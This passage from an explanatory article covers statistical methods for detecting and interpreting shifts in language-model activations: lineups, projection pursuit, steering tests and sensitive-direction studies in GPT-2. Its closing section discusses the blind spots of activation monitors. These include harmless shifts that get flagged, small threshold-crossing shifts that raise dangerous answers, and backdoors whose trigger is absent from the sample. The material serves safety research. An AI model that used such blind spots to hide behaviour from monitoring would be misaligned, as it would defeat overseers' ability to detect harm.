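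Lineups have supported an apparent separation between groups in one set of gene measurements but not in another. Buja and colleagues searched 72 leukaemia samples with 3,571 variables for the view that best separated three types of the disease. Most of the plots with shuffled labels also showed separate groups, but the real plot showed the clearest separation. Cook examined a published plot in which 48 wasps, measured on 40 variables, formed four groups. In the lineup, that plot looked no different from plots with randomly assigned labels. *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (2023) cites the risk of reading too much into plots like this as a reason to use lineups.

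Roy Chowdhury, Cook and colleagues (2014), in *Utilizing Distance Metrics on Lineups to Examine What People Read*, studied how well people recruited online could pick the real plot out of a lineup of shuffled ones. The lineups showed projection pursuit views of small samples, including one with 30 points in 20 dimensions and one with 100 dimensions, only two of which contained a real difference. People picked the real plot more often, and faster, the more its separation exceeded that of the most extreme shuffled plot. In some lineups a shuffled plot scored higher and many people still picked the real one, so the separation score did not capture everything they could see.

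A real difference gets harder to tell from chance as dimensions are added. In *Using visual statistical inference to better understand random class separations*, Roy Chowdhury, Cook and colleagues (2015) considered two groups of 15 points that are six standard deviations apart in one dimension and the same in all the others. They added up the absolute differences between the group means over all the dimensions. The real difference adds about 5.7 to this total, however many dimensions there are. By their formula, noise alone gives the total a standard deviation of 2.2 in 100 dimensions, and would give it a standard deviation of 14 in 4,096.

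Viewers also differ considerably in skill. *Human Factors Influencing Visual Statistical Inference* (2014) reviews experiments in which practice made viewers faster but no more accurate. Majumder, Hofmann and Cook found in *Validation of Visual Statistical Inference, Applied to Linear Models* (2013) that lineups performed about as well as conventional tests on simple linear models, but they saw little need for a lineup where a conventional test exists. The permutation test is enough for a shift in the mean, while a lineup is more useful for gaps, rings and small stray groups.

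With 500 activations in 4,096 dimensions, a search can separate any two groups perfectly, so all 20 plots might look the same. The researcher should then plot only activations that were held out from the search, in both the real plot and the shuffled ones.

### Finding out what the direction means

Once chance is an unlikely explanation, the researcher sorts the held-out prompts by their projection onto the direction and reads those at both ends and some from the middle. Benign prompts that lie as far out as the new ones are especially informative because they show which harmless inputs can produce the same activation along that direction.

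A researcher can easily find a theme in twenty prompts after the fact, so they should test any explanation on prompts they did not use to form it. For example, someone who has read only the description "requests phrased as fiction" could look at 50 new pairs of prompts and predict which prompt in each pair lies further along the direction. Guessing would give about 25 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 3.5, so 40 correct would strongly support the description.

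Comparing projection pursuit with simpler methods shows whether the search was necessary. The researcher computes the mean difference between baseline and new activations and trains a linear probe to separate them, both using only the half of the data that was searched. If the mean difference separates the held-out samples as well as the direction from projection pursuit does, the search has added little. If the probe does much better, the search has missed a departure. If neither separates them but a permutation test with a kurtosis index gives a small p-value, the distribution has probably changed shape without a shift in its mean.

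The angle between two directions also needs a baseline. Unrelated directions in 4,096 whitened dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a cosine of 0.3 shows substantial agreement even though the directions are 73° apart.

### Changing activations along the direction

A direction can separate two samples even if the model does not use it. To test whether the model uses it, the researcher steers benign activations along the direction and measures how the output changes. A common measure is the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities before and after steering, which is 0 if they are identical.

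Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, reported that small changes to activations often have almost no effect on the model's output. They rotated activations of GPT-2 Small in random directions while keeping their length constant. The output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. When they started from artificial activations with realistic means and covariances, the output changed immediately. A researcher who tests only a small change could therefore dismiss a direction that the model uses.

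They also found that moving an activation towards another real one changed the output sooner than moving it towards a random point. This suggested that differences between real activations lie along directions the model is sensitive to. But *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) identified a flaw in the comparison. The direction from an activation x to a target y is y − x, which includes the negative of x, so moving halfway to the target removes half of the original activation. That loss alone can change the output.

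Lee and Heimersheim replaced this direction with the difference between two other points, so that it no longer included the activation they were changing. The two points were either real activations or random points with the same covariance. On about 2 million tokens at layer 6, the old directions changed the output more than the new ones. Among the new directions, those from real activations and those from random points differed little in their effect. Heimersheim has since noted on the earlier report that he is less confident in its result.

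The choice of random directions also matters. Directions drawn uniformly from the whole space had less effect than those that matched the covariance of real activations. Every set of sparse autoencoder features that Lee and Heimersheim tested had more effect than the uniform directions, so that comparison alone would have made all of them look special. Some sets had more effect than the covariance-matched directions and others had less, depending on the type of autoencoder and how many features it used at once.

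To test a direction found by projection pursuit, a researcher could draw 99 covariance-matched directions and apply all 100 at the same lengths, including the length of the observed shift. If the projection pursuit direction changes the output more than each of the other 99, p = 1/100. The researcher should also test the plain mean difference δ, because Sadeghi and Becker found that steering usually worked better near δ than along the best direction for detection.

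A useful reverse test is to subtract the shift from the new activations. If the shift caused the change in the model's behaviour, this should bring the behaviour back towards normal. Subtractions along the control directions need to remove an equally large part of each activation, or the test will have the same flaw as the earlier experiments.

A changed output is more convincing when it fits the direction's proposed meaning. If the direction supposedly represents German, adding it should make the model answer in German. Garbled text may only mean that the edit produced an activation unlike any the model normally computes. Realistic activations are hard to construct. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), even artificial activations that shared several statistical properties with real ones lacked the plateaus that surround real activations.

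### Unusual is not the same as harmful

With enough data, a test can detect differences too small to matter. Cook describes a study that compared efficiency under 36 wind directions, using nearly half a million flights at Seattle's airport. The best and worst directions differed with a p-value of at most 10⁻¹⁵, but 31 of the other 34 also showed significant differences, largely because there were so many flights. Similarly, with a million independent activations in each sample, a shift of 0.01 standard deviations would be seven standard errors from zero. Researchers should therefore report the size of a shift along with its p-value.

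A large shift can also be harmless, like the one that made Feng and colleagues' monitor flag safe conversations in Swahili. The shift is measured from whichever inputs the researcher collected as normal, so its size doesn't show whether the model's behavior or people's use of its answers is harmful. If a safety officer and a poisoner send exactly the same question about a chemical, the model computes the same activations for both, so comparing activations can't tell the two people apart.

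A small shift can have serious consequences if the model's behaviour depends on a threshold. Suppose the model gives a dangerous answer whenever an activation lies more than two standard deviations above the benign mean along some direction, as 2.3% of benign activations do. If every activation shifts up by half a standard deviation along that direction, the share rises to 6.7%. This makes dangerous answers almost three times as common, although hardly any single activation looks unusual.

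Other harmful changes produce no shift in the sample. A backdoor stays hidden if none of the new prompts contains its trigger. If the supposedly benign baseline already includes the harmful behaviour, more of the same behaviour will look normal.

To link a shift to harm, the researcher also has to examine the model's answers. People can judge the answers to held-out prompts without knowing where the activations lie. The researcher can then compare the 10% of prompts whose activations lie furthest along the direction with the 10% at the other end. If 20% of the answers are harmful in both groups, the direction may describe a real change in the inputs, but it doesn't help find harmful answers.
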